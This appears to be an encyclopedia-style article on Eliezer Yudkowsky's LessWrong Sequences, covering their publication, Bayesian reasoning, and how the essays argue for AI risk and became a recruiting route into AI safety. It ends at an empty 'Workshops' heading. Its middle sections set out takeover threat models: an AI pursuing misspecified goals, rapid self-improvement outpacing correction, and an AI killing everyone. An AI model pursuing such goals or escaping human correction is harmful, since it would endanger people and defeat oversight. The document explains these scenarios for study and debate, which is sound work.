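# The LessWrong Sequences as an introduction to AI risk

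## What the Sequences are and how they were written

The Sequences are several hundred essays on how to reason well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), published them on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, between 2006 and 2009. He had earlier founded a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essays cover probability theory, the psychology of error, evolution, quantum physics, consciousness and ethics. Only a minority deal directly with AI, but they became a common first reading for people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Much of the later argument about the essays concerns their use as an introduction to this risk.

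The name comes from Yudkowsky's habit of grouping posts on one theme into a series, or "sequence". According to LessWrong's *original sequences*, an index of the old groupings, only about half of the essays belonged to one. People now use "the Sequences" loosely for all the essays, or for the book that MIRI later made from them.

### Two blogs

Overcoming Bias opened on 20 November 2006 as a group blog under Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice on another blog three days later, lists the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the first contributors. Hanson complained that human minds lean towards overconfidence and wishful thinking and, worse, that people tend to believe they have already corrected for this.

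The contributors disagreed about what a bias was. The dated list of posts in LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* has three views from the blog's first week. Bostrom described bias as a non-rational factor that pushes beliefs systematically in one direction. Hanson preferred "cheaply avoidable error". Yudkowsky thought there were too many ways of being wrong for a definition to be much use, and that one should start from observed patterns of error.

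At this stage Yudkowsky was an occasional contributor, writing only five of the first 48 posts. His first essay, *The Martial Art of Rationality*, came out on 22 November and compared training the mind to training muscles. He published daily from August 2007 until May 2009. He recalls in *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his own site, that he suspected he would write faster if he forced himself to publish every day, and he judged the experiment "a smashing success". The blog drew about a quarter of a million pageviews a month in that period.

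Yudkowsky posted daily, so each post had to be short, and an argument that needed 20,000 words came out in a dozen pieces over a fortnight, each depending on the ones before. Readers argued in the comments, and he wrote some essays in reply. *Zombie Responses*, for example, answers objections to a long essay he had posted the day before. He later pointed readers to a graph of which posts depended on which, and suggested that reading in chronological order might help.

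By early 2009 the topics on Overcoming Bias had spread well beyond bias, and Yudkowsky left to start LessWrong. Hanson kept the older blog and, according to Overcoming Bias' *About*, made it his personal site. LessWrong was a community blog where any member could eventually post, and readers could vote comments up or down and reply in threads. Yudkowsky tested it in February, when only administrators could post, partly to see how voting would affect the tone of discussion. According to *Timeline of the rationality community*, he opened it to other writers on 5 March. His old posts were copied over from Overcoming Bias as starting material, which gave the new site a large body of shared reading from its first weeks.

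### From posts to a book

Later readers had no obvious place to start in the archive, so MIRI released an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in March 2015. It came out two days before Yudkowsky finished *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his novel-length fan fiction on the same themes. Rob Bensinger, who edited the ebook, wrote in his release post, *Rationality* (2015), that the old series had looked "more like a complicated, looping web than like a line". He picked 333 blog posts, 58 of which had not belonged to a named sequence, and put them into 26 groups lettered A to Z. He also added five older essays from Yudkowsky's site and wrote six introductions. Together, these make up the "around 340" pieces mentioned in MIRI's announcement, *Rationality* (2015), which also sorts the 26 groups into six books.

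The result runs to about 600,000 words, roughly the length of *War and Peace*, and takes about forty hours to read at 250 words a minute. It contains a little under half of what Yudkowsky posted in those years. Bensinger rewrote some passages and mostly left the rest unchanged, including the jibes at religion. When a reader objected that these would drive believers away, Bensinger replied that the view of religion as false was so deeply embedded in the material that removing it would mean writing another book.

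The first print editions came in 2018, when MIRI began selling revised paperbacks of the first two of the six books, *Map and Territory* at $6.50 and *How to Actually Change Your Mind* at $8 (*Announcing a new edition of “Rationality”*). On its book page, *Rationality*, MIRI promised the other four "over the coming months", but there is no sign that they ever appeared. Someone who has read "the Sequences" may therefore have read the blog in date order, the 2015 ebook, only the two paperbacks, or thirty posts found by following links.

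### Bayes' theorem

One of the two ideas found throughout nearly all of this material is Bayes' theorem, a short result in probability theory that gives a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, one of the older essays, teaches it using the example of a medical test.

Suppose that 1% of women aged forty who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of the women who do not. If a woman in this group tests positive, how likely is it that she has cancer?

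Most doctors who faced this question in the studies Yudkowsky cites answered somewhere between 70% and 80%. Only about 15% got it right. The easiest way to the right answer is to count people. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. The other 9,900 do not have cancer, but 9.6% of them, about 950, test positive too. That makes 1,030 positive tests, of which 80 belong to women with cancer, and 80 divided by 1,030 is 7.8%. The same calculation in symbols, with the bar read as "given", is:

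P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

The 1% is the *prior*, the probability before the new evidence, and the 7.8% is the *posterior*, the probability after it. The doctors ignored the prior. They knew that 80% of women with cancer test positive and wrongly concluded that 80% of women who test positive have cancer. Doctors did much better when researchers gave the problem as head counts instead of percentages, with 46% solving it.

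A quicker way to do the sum is to divide the rate of true positives, 80%, by the rate of false positives, 9.6%, which gives about 8.3. This number, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how strongly a positive result favours cancer. The odds before the test were 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 8.3 gives 8.3 to 99, or about 1 to 12, which is one woman in thirteen. A positive result therefore makes cancer nearly eight times as probable, but the woman is still very probably healthy. If only one woman in a million had the disease, a positive result on a test about as good as this one would raise a woman's chance of having it to only about one in 100,000.

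Yudkowsky draws lessons from this that apply beyond medicine. Evidence should raise or lower a prior belief rather than replace it. An observation counts as evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

His essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* draws the further consequence that nobody can expect evidence, on average, to move their belief in a particular direction. In the screening example, 8,970 of the 10,000 women test negative, and 20 of those have cancer, so a negative result lowers the chance of cancer from 1% to about 0.2%. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, is exactly the original 1%. So anyone who would count a positive result as support for a theory must count a negative one against it, if only slightly, and counting both as support is an arithmetical error.

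The origin of priors is harder to explain. Yudkowsky jokes that scientists settle them by an annual vote and everyone else downloads them, then answers that a prior is right or wrong like any other belief, because one can check it against the world. That is true for breast cancer, since someone can count patients. But there are no cases to count for an event with no track record, so two people who both accept Bayes' theorem can start from very different priors and still disagree widely after seeing the same evidence.

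### Heuristics and biases

The other idea is that human error has a pattern. Around 1970 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began giving people questions that had a correct answer in logic or probability theory, and looking for patterns in the wrong answers. They found mistakes that nearly everybody made in the same direction, whereas random mistakes would cancel out in a large group. They proposed that people answer hard questions with mental shortcuts, or *heuristics*, which usually work well enough but fail predictably in certain conditions. These predictable failures are called *biases*, and the research that grew from this work is known as the heuristics-and-biases programme.

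One example in the 2015 book is whether a shy man is more likely to be a librarian or a salesperson. Most people say librarian, because a shy man resembles their picture of one, but judging probability by resemblance ignores how many librarians and salespeople there are. The book gives a ratio of 75 salespeople to each librarian in the United States. A reader who checked this against official statistics, in the comments on LessWrong's *New edition of Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, got 96 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that half of librarians and a tenth of salespeople are shy. At the book's ratio, there are 7,500 salespeople for every 100 librarians, so 750 shy salespeople for every 50 shy librarians, and the chance that the shy man is a librarian is about 6%. At the reader's ratio, it is about 5%.

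This is the same mistake the doctors made, but about occupations instead of tumours, and it shows how Yudkowsky combines the two ideas. He uses probability theory as the standard of good reasoning and the psychology experiments as a list of the ways people depart from it. He treats that list as a practical guide to where readers should distrust their own minds. Psychologists have since repeated many of the experiments, with mixed results.

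### What the groups of essays teach

An early version of LessWrong's guide for newcomers said that without two groups of posts, on mysterious answers and on reductionism, "nothing else on Less Wrong will make much sense". In the book's order, their material begins with **belief and evidence**. Yudkowsky compares a belief to a map, which is good to the extent that it matches the territory. His test of a belief is whether it lets its holder predict what will happen. In *Fake Explanations*, a teacher shows her physics students a metal plate beside a radiator, and the side nearer the heat is cooler. The students suggest conduction, but she had turned the plate round before they came in. They could have said "conduction" whichever side was hot, so it explained nothing.

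The second book's essays on biases are mostly about motivated reasoning. Yudkowsky criticizes people who decide first and collect arguments afterwards. Such people can be clever and well read without being any more accurate, because the arguments had no part in choosing the conclusion. He applies this to party politics, self-deception, and groups whose admiration for a leader or an idea reinforces itself, a process he calls an "affective death spiral".

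Yudkowsky argues in the essays on words that a word is a label for a cluster of similar things, and that many disputes are about the label. For example, two people who disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there may agree about all the vibrations in the air. He proposes that both sides stop using the disputed word and say what they mean without it.

**Reductionism**, as Yudkowsky uses the term, is the view that the world has only one level, physics, and that "hand", "aeroplane" and "mind" are useful, less detailed descriptions of it. A hand, for example, is just its fingers, palm and thumb. Much of this group argues against the philosophers' "zombie", an imaginary being physically identical to a person but with no inner experience. Yudkowsky thinks the idea is incoherent when examined closely.

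He then spends a long series on quantum physics. He teaches some of the mathematics, but also argues that the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, is plainly the best reading of the theory. Physicists were slow to accept it, he says, because the ordinary rules of science give them no way to choose between theories that predict the same results, while Bayesian reasoning does.

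The essays on mind start from evolution. Natural selection produced eyes and brains without foresight or intention, and Yudkowsky uses it to get readers used to the idea of a process that achieves things but is nothing like a human planner. People do not pursue the "aim" of the process that made them, since they want sugar and company rather than as many descendants as possible.

On ethics, Yudkowsky holds that human values are many and can't be reduced to a single principle, and that no argument would persuade every possible mind to share them. He does not conclude that everything is permissible. In one companion series he recommends keeping certain prohibitions even when one has thought of a clever reason to break them, and in another, on "fun theory", he discusses what it would be like to live in a much better world.

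The last book is about effort. It contains an account of Yudkowsky's early mistakes, several essays on the difference between trying to do something and doing it, and a final group of essays on how people who care about reasoning might work together.

### Why he began with reasoning

None of the 26 groups has artificial intelligence in its title, which is odd for the main written work of someone whose job was AI. The reason lies in Yudkowsky's earlier experience. Around 2001 he set up a mailing list, SL4, to discuss advanced technology. LessWrong's *history of less wrong* describes him there as repeatedly frustrated that the people he argued with could not think in ways he found obvious. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem and failed. He then withdrew to work on AI safety by himself, made less progress than he had hoped, and turned to teaching the general skills he thought the work required.

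That history was written years later, but Yudkowsky's 2009 LessWrong essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* supports it. In it he wrote that "after years of bogging down" on behalf of his institute, he had given up the direct approach and taken on "the job of creating rationalists". He thought that people reasoned badly about AI because they reasoned badly about most things, and that the weakness showed more with AI because the subject was unfamiliar and the stakes were enormous. He openly hoped for recruits, but he expected many of the people he taught to take up other causes and wrote that this was fine. He still had an ambitious audience in mind. In his 2015 preface to *Rationality*, he says that he wrote to help people solve "big, difficult, important problems", and he counts that choice among his mistakes.

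One of his own essays offers a reason why the detour is so long. He argues that people evolved in small groups where everyone knew roughly the same things, and so they expect to explain any idea in a step or two. LessWrong's summaries of the essays in *Rationality* describe the difficulty as one of long chains of inference. If a speaker's conclusion is ten steps from what the audience believes and he explains only the tenth, he will sound mad, or at least arrogant. The honest solution is to start from something the audience already accepts and build from there.

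When Yudkowsky raised the problem of "Friendly AI", his name for a powerful AI that would be good for people, listeners tended to respond immediately by proposing one simple goal to give the machine. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a reader's summary of the fifth book, recounts that he found he had to write the series on evolution, purposes and affective death spirals before he could explain what was wrong with that answer.

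## How the essays lead from rationality to AI risk

Yudkowsky never set out his case for AI risk from start to finish in the blog essays. The closest he came was *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), which defends the claim that a future without goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He wrote that this claim relied on more of his posts than any other claim. A full defence would go back through 75% of them, so he stated the conclusion and assumed that his readers knew the arguments.

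The argument runs as follows. A mind is a physical process, and intelligence is its ability to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Minds can differ from ours in almost any respect, including which outcomes they rank highly. Evolution shows that a powerful process can lack every human value. Human values are so complicated that copying them slightly wrong could ruin the result. If a self-improving AI pulls ahead quickly, nobody will have time to correct the mistake.

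### Minds as physical processes

On Yudkowsky's reductionist view, a mind is just its working parts, and a machine could in principle do the same work. He applies this to AI in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). An AI is only its program, so if nothing in the program stops it from doing something, no inner person will step in. People who hear that an AI might do something appalling often think of the reasons they would refuse, and conclude that no such AI could exist. Yudkowsky thinks they are imagining a ghost in the machine that looks over the program and can reject it.

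*Value is Fragile* addresses another form of the same mistake, the belief that a superintelligence, a mind far beyond human ability, would notice that its goal was worthless and change it. The machine could judge the goal only by the standards it already has. Someone who accepts this will expect that a machine could match a human brain, and also that intelligence alone would not make it kind.

### Intelligence as steering

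In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that one can often predict the result a much cleverer mind will achieve without predicting its steps. He cannot guess the chess champion Garry Kasparov's next move, but he can be confident that Kasparov will beat a weaker grandmaster. When a friend drives him to the airport through a strange city, he can predict that they will reach the airport without knowing any of the turns. He only needs to know what the friend wants and that the friend is competent.

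He turns this into a measurement in *Optimization* (2008). A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost every way of arranging them gives something that is not a car. The designers hit a tiny target in a huge space. To measure how tiny, list all the possible outcomes, count those that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and compare:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number ranked at least as high as the actual one)

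If only one possible outcome in a million would be as good as the actual one, the result represents about 20 bits of optimization. Someone who opens a four-digit combination lock on the first try has hit one outcome in 10,000, or about 13 bits. Outcomes are ranked by the goals of the process under study, so the formula applies equally to a surgeon and a poisoner.

Yudkowsky distinguishes intelligence from optimization power. *Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting small targets in many different fields while using few resources. By that standard evolution is stupid, because although it produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, it needed millions of species and vast stretches of time.

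In the comments, Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, and that one can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some preference. Another commenter noted that the formula ignores the resources used, so the "best" method would usually be to try every possibility. Yudkowsky had already proposed dividing by those resources, which deals with this objection. On preferences, he replied that talk of goals has to improve prediction. Saying that a coin "wants" to land heads adds nothing if it always lands heads, but someone who knows that the chess computer Deep Blue is trying to win can forecast the end of a game without forecasting the moves. He conceded that nobody can calculate the number exactly for most real problems, and treated it as an ideal.

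The definition matters to the argument about AI because it sets aside whether a machine "really" thinks. Yudkowsky writes that if an AI breaks into the internet, builds molecular machines and kills everyone, they are dead whether or not the AI was merely mechanical. Readers learn to ask how capable a system is and what it is steering towards, and to give much less weight to whether it is conscious or resembles a person.

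### Possible minds and human guesses

*The Design Space of Minds-in-General* is Yudkowsky's main case against guessing a system's aims by assuming that every mind wants roughly what people want. He draws a map on which all of humanity is a small dot, because members of a species that reproduces sexually cannot differ much in basic design. The region around the dot contains minds that are smarter than people but still recognisably people, a larger region contains whatever those might grow into, and all other minds lie beyond that. He says two AIs might have less in common than a human and a petunia, so it makes little sense to ask what "AIs" will do.

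He supports the picture with arithmetic. If we count only the minds that a description of a trillion bits or less can specify, there are about two to the trillionth power of them. A claim that all minds do something therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has that many chances to be true. LessWrong's *mind design space* adds that this is easy to forget because people can safely assume a great deal about any stranger, such as that he feels anger and can see, and they seldom notice that these traits are specific results of human evolution.

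The arithmetic shows how many minds are possible, but it does not give the probability that engineers will build any particular one. As critics of the argument later stressed, engineers do not pick designs at random. The arithmetic does rule out the reassuring claim that any intelligent being must come to share our values.

Yudkowsky thinks a lack of imagination does not fully explain why people expect other processes to choose as humans would. His example in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* is a group of biologists who, before 1966, believed that predators would evolve to limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. A person trying to save a hungry tribe might well propose smaller families, but would not think of telling everyone to have as many children as possible and eat each other's. The biologists searched for solutions with human brains, found one that humans would like, and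 then constructed reasons why natural selection would favour it. Yudkowsky remarks that there is "a fairly heavy subtext here about Unfriendly AI".

According to Yudkowsky, the biologist Michael Wade later created in the laboratory the conditions these biologists had imagined, and the adult insects responded by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Wade did select groups of flour beetles for size. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, groups selected to be large averaged 178 beetles and groups selected to be small averaged 20. But the cannibalism result is doubtful. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, writes that he does not see it in the paper Yudkowsky cites. The warning about wishful prediction does not depend on that result, though the gruesome ending makes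 the story memorable.

### Evolution as a designer

So far the argument has shown only that a powerful process with alien aims is possible. Yudkowsky's real example is natural selection, which he discusses at length in *An Alien God*. Foxes look well designed for catching rabbits, and rabbits for escaping foxes, which would be odd goals for a single designer to have. There is no such designer, only a process in which genes that leave more copies become more common among foxes and, separately, among rabbits.

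Natural selection also does not reduce suffering unless that helps an animal reproduce. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. They will have no more young by then, so a painless death would neither help nor harm their reproduction, and selection does nothing to bring one about. It cannot plan either. The nerves of the human retina run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through to the brain. An engineer would turn the retina round, but evolution changes one piece at a time, and an animal with a half-turned retina is blind. Still, over millions of years this process has produced eyes, wings and brains.

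*Thou Art Godshatter* explains why natural selection, which favoured only reproduction, produced people who use contraception and eat sweets that do them no good. Early animals could not reason that eating fat in autumn would let them survive the winter and breed in spring. Selection gave them brains that found fat rewarding, because the reward was immediate and, over the long run, went along with having more offspring. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. Passing on genes never became a goal in itself, and Yudkowsky notes that nobody had an explicit concept of this criterion before the twentieth century. Selection by that single criterion had produced many separate desires, which he calls "a thousand shards of desire".

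The example supports the AI argument in two ways. It shows that a strong optimiser can exist without any kindness, and that a process which selects for one thing can create minds that want something else. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second rests on a single case, and critics have since argued about how closely building an AI resembles it. Readers still tend to leave these essays expecting that a created mind will not want what its maker intended unless someone takes great care.

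### The trouble with a near miss

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) explains why it is difficult to write down human values for an AI that will not acquire them by itself. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair, so you show the pump her photograph and ask it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which meets your request but does not save her.

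In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky imagines that you wish for your mother to be out of a burning building, and an explosion throws her body clear. If you forbid explosions, she might fall from a second-floor window and break her neck. Each further patch leaves other disasters open, because you never specified that you wanted her alive, unhurt and not terrified. You would also give up the family dog to save her, but not another person, and perhaps not even a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains "an entire human morality". He thinks a complete description of that morality would be very long, but not infinite.

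*Value is Fragile* argues that human values are fragile as well as complicated, so losing just one could leave a future with almost nothing worthwhile in it. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but never gets bored, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind cares about the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not about whether it has really done so, and spends eternity enjoying achievements that never happened. A third has every value except concern for conscious experience, and makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he admits he doesn't know whether this is possible. He doesn't claim that every value is this important, only that more than one is.

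Yudkowsky's argument about boredom depends heavily on the earlier essays. He grants that exploring helps a mind learn, but only up to a point. A gambler facing a row of slot machines should try several to find out which pays best, then play that one for the rest of the night. Most possible minds, he says, would explore only as long as it was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. He considers the human desire for novelty for its own sake a quirk of our evolution.

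Hanson commented under the essay that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this grand conclusion. He asked whether the universe had really been so lucky to produce human-like values instead of others. Yudkowsky answered that the path only looks lucky because we judge it by the values it gave us. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky judged how likely other minds were to share some human traits, but gave little argument for his estimates. He put the chance that an evolved alien species would have something like pleasure and pain as high, something like human boredom as medium, and a sense of humour as low. For an AI with a badly chosen goal, he lowered the chance of pleasure and pain to medium and of boredom to low.

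The thought experiments support the claim that losing one value could be ruinous, but each involves a mind with complete control of the future and no rivals. In a world of many competing minds, a dull or mistaken one might lose influence or have to trade with others. Yudkowsky has a separate theory of what makes a value right. For most readers, the practical lesson is that a powerful AI will be dangerous by default, and that getting its goals almost right does not make it safe.

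### The 2008 debate over a sudden takeoff

Even if the earlier arguments are right, the danger could be manageable if AI systems gained power slowly, because people could notice a bad goal and fix it. Yudkowsky thought they might not have time. An AI good at designing AI could improve itself, the improved version could do this even better, and the process might run so fast that one project overtook the rest of the world. People usually call this "foom".

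Hanson challenged the idea on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the resulting posts, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to develop, in private, a group of tools that help make one another and so improve together in a rapid burst. It would keep the improvements to itself and emerge able to dominate most industries. Such bursts do sometimes happen, but by Hanson's count no more than three had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

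Hanson then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team did so, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought this was about as good a start as UberTool could hope for. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed, having displaced almost nothing. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, so even a glimpse of modern software would not have helped Engelbart much.

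Yudkowsky took his precedents from the first life and the human brain rather than from farming and industry. He asked what distinguished these two cases, in which something really had taken over the world, from Engelbart's. He thought the difference was how much early gains help produce later ones, and especially "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into the competitor itself. A mouse makes an engineer somewhat faster without changing the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrites its own program changes the thing that does the rewriting. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

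Hanson and Yudkowsky also agreed on some points. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. For example, a few crucial design choices widen the gap, while leaks of information and a need for other firms' products narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the list after Hanson reworded a sentence, and he proposed additions. He objected to the word "friendliness" in Hanson's title because he used it to describe a mind's goals and behaviour, and he thought a mind far more powerful than any other could still be friendly. Hanson did not rule out another great jump in growth, but he expected it to come from software copies of human brains and to spread through the economy instead of staying with one project.

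Their main disagreement was therefore about whether progress in AI would come from a few deep insights or many small ones, and whether rivals could copy it. Hanson thought that life had wiped out every trace of its competitors, whereas farming and industry had left much more room for others, mostly because information had become harder to keep secret. That is some reason for optimism about software, which people can copy and steal. But Engelbart is only one case, and his failure shows little about machines that can do the research themselves. Yudkowsky's cases, life and the human brain, are at least as far from AI, since both spread over immense periods and no other species could study the advance and copy it.

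Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed after the exchange. They debated again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky wrote a long technical report on the question in 2013. Later writers also disagreed. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* lists Bostrom and Yudkowsky among those who argue that a fast leap is possible, and contrasts them with other authors. The ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* contains only Yudkowsky's essays, so readers who know the subject only from that book will not have read Hanson's side.

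### What the essays take for granted

Yudkowsky argues at length that intelligence does not bring human values with it, and that human values are hard to specify. He says much less about what kind of system a powerful AI will be. His measure of optimisation applies only to a process that ranks outcomes consistently. One commenter on *Optimization* doubted that people have such a ranking, since a person may want safety, get bored, seek adventure and then want safety again. Yudkowsky did not count going round in such circles as optimising. That leaves open whether a capable AI must pursue one steady goal without limit, as Yudkowsky assumes in all the examples in *Value is Fragile*, or could be as changeable as its makers.

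The essays also predate the rise of deep learning, which became the leading approach to AI only after 2012. In deep learning, engineers train a large artificial neural network on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The owner of the Outcome Pump has to enter a goal as an explicit formula, but nobody builds a language model that way. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing, so it can easily explain why no one would want their mother blown out of a building. But its makers adjust it according to how it behaves, without directly choosing its goals, and this process is closer to evolution as described in *Thou Art Godshatter* than to the pump.

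In May 2024, after people had cited *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* as a failed prediction that AI would not understand human values, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the story contains no AI and is about how much one would have to put into a machine to make it *want* the right things. A machine could know what people value and not care. The original text fits this reading, since the pump understands nothing. But some people had taken the story to mean that AI would not understand human values. *value is complex and fragile*, a retelling from 2012, introduces the same burning building with the warning that a mind which did not evolve with us "wouldn't know what not to do".

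## How the essays became a standard introduction to AI risk

When LessWrong began in 2009, most of its content was Yudkowsky's old posts, and members soon expected newcomers to read them. An old About page on LessWrong recommended the list of sequences as "the best place to start" in the archives and called the posts the site's philosophical foundation. *Introduction to LessWrong Subculture*, another older guide, warned that people who joined in without some preparation would probably be "pretty lost".

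According to *Introduction to the Sequence Reruns* (2011), many members meant to read the archive but never did, because it was so long and because old posts felt like work while new ones felt like fun. New posts often assumed knowledge of the old ideas, so anyone who skipped the archive had trouble keeping up. From April 2011, volunteers reposted 702 of Yudkowsky's posts in date order, one a day, each with a short summary and a new comment thread. The series was still running in April 2013.

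### Why newcomers ended up with these essays

Around 2010, someone who wanted to read about AI risk at length had little to choose from. There were a few papers, such as Steve Omohundro's 2008 article on the drives an advanced AI would probably develop, and Yudkowsky had written a chapter on AI for an academic book on global catastrophes. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular book on the danger, didn't come out until 2013. The essays were free and longer than all of these combined, and readers could argue about them with other people who took the subject seriously.

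Much of the research discussion also took place on LessWrong. MIRI's researchers posted there, and in 2018 the site's staff opened the Alignment Forum, a companion site for work on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong. A student who came to LessWrong to read about a technical problem was therefore on the site that hosted the essays, among people who quoted them.

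People on LessWrong talked in terms from the essays. The site's guide for new users compares this to a mathematics conference, where everyone assumes that everyone else knows calculus. One of the ideas it expects newcomers to know is "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers", shorthand for Yudkowsky's point that people do not pursue the "aim" of natural selection. In a discussion of AI, a member can use the phrase to suggest that a system trained for one thing may end up wanting another. Only someone who knows the essay can follow the argument and dispute it. *Yes, a blog*, an early post praising the site, describes this shared language as one of its main attractions, because people with good ideas would find "a context, a language, and a community" ready to understand them.

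People who only want to discuss AI on LessWrong have a practical reason to read the Sequences' essays about probability and self-deception. Moderators now read every new member's first post or comment before it appears, and they are more likely to approve it if the writer understands the basics taught in the Sequences. They hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard, and may reject a post if the writer doesn't seem to have tried to understand the site's culture. Newcomers may disagree with common views, but the moderators want them to answer the existing arguments. In the comments on the site's welcome page, one moderator told a newcomer that even a lot of academic work did not fit LessWrong because it lacked certain background assumptions about how to reason and argue.

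Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave another explanation in the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report, *April 2019* (2019). The fund is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Habryka thought many early arguments for AI risk were "weird", in that they were hard to test by experiment. They relied on logic, game theory and guesses about how technology develops, and many educated people distrust such arguments. He wrote that making progress on these arguments required a group of people with the skills and habits to discuss them at length. He counted LessWrong, the Sequences, HPMOR and the Center for Applied Rationality's (CFAR) workshops among the main reasons such a group existed.

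Habryka was well placed to see this happen, but he was not neutral. He ran the site and was technically an employee of CFAR, to which he was recommending a grant. A less flattering implication of his explanation is that people who had learned from Yudkowsky what a good argument looks like were more likely to be persuaded by his arguments.

### A Harry Potter novel as a way in

Many people came to the essays through Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), which he posted in installments from February 2010 to March 2015. In this version, Harry was raised by an Oxford professor on science and science fiction, and he starts running experiments on magic when he arrives at a school for wizards.

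In the same report for the Long-Term Future Fund, Habryka described how he thought the book taught scientific thinking. Readers follow Harry's thoughts as he forms a hypothesis, makes a prediction and drops the hypothesis when the prediction fails. The characters need real findings from psychology and genetics to work out what to do. Yudkowsky leaves enough clues for readers to solve the central puzzles before the end, and many did. Some characters care intensely about humanity's long-term future and act on that concern, and readers who take them as models can come away with a strong sense of personal duty.

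Habryka estimated that the book had hundreds of thousands of readers or more, and wrote that it had more reviews than any other Harry Potter story on FanFiction.net. He also wrote, without giving a count, that a substantial number of the "top people" in his community had come in through the book, including some of that round's grant recipients and some of its grantmakers.

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is about magic and has almost nothing directly about AI, so it works as an introduction mainly by making readers curious about its author. In the welcome-page comments on LessWrong, one person reports finding the site through HPMOR as a child and returning about ten years later. Another had just arrived from the novel, felt "a little overwhelmed", and asked where to begin and whether anything was out of date. A member answered that the Sequences were still the place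 to start, and suggested other essays in case the newcomer couldn't get into them.

Some people tried to speed this up by giving the book to gifted students. In 2019 the fund's managers recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies to students at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The grant was to cover about 650 participants, at roughly $43 each. Habryka argued that such students were very able and had not yet chosen a university or a career, so one engaging book might change what they did with their lives. A private donor paid for the project before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, had reached a decision.

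A crowdfunding campaign paid for a separate and larger effort in Russia. Its organiser reports in *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian* that he printed 21,000 copies, of which 11,000 went to the people who had paid for them. He began offering the rest to winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science and other sciences. Of the first 400 winners who received the novel, about 250 also asked for a Russian translation of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on the danger from AI, which came in the same parcel.

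By January 2025 the organiser had contact details for 1,500 winners who had received the novel, including more than 60 medallists at the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. According to his account in *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum*, he had followed up only by emailing some of the school pupils about a fellowship, which a couple of them won. He was looking for a Russian speaker with time to contact the rest and persuade them to work on AI risk.

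Reactions to his post were divided. One medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad saw no value in giving the book to potential researchers, and did not think olympiad medallists were an especially useful audience. Another, who had got into AI safety partly by reading HPMOR ten years earlier, thought the plan was extremely reasonable. The organiser claimed that nearly everyone of Russian origin who works on AI safety came to it through the book, but he offered this as an anecdote, and he had spent years and a good deal of his own money distributing the book.

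The organiser also disputed part of the case for the 2019 grant. Habryka had called the competence of the team behind that grant the weakest link in his argument, but had been reassured by its coordination with the Russian printers. The organiser replied that there had been no coordination and he was surprised to learn the grant existed. Neither project seems to have checked how many students read the book or what they did afterwards.

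### Workshops

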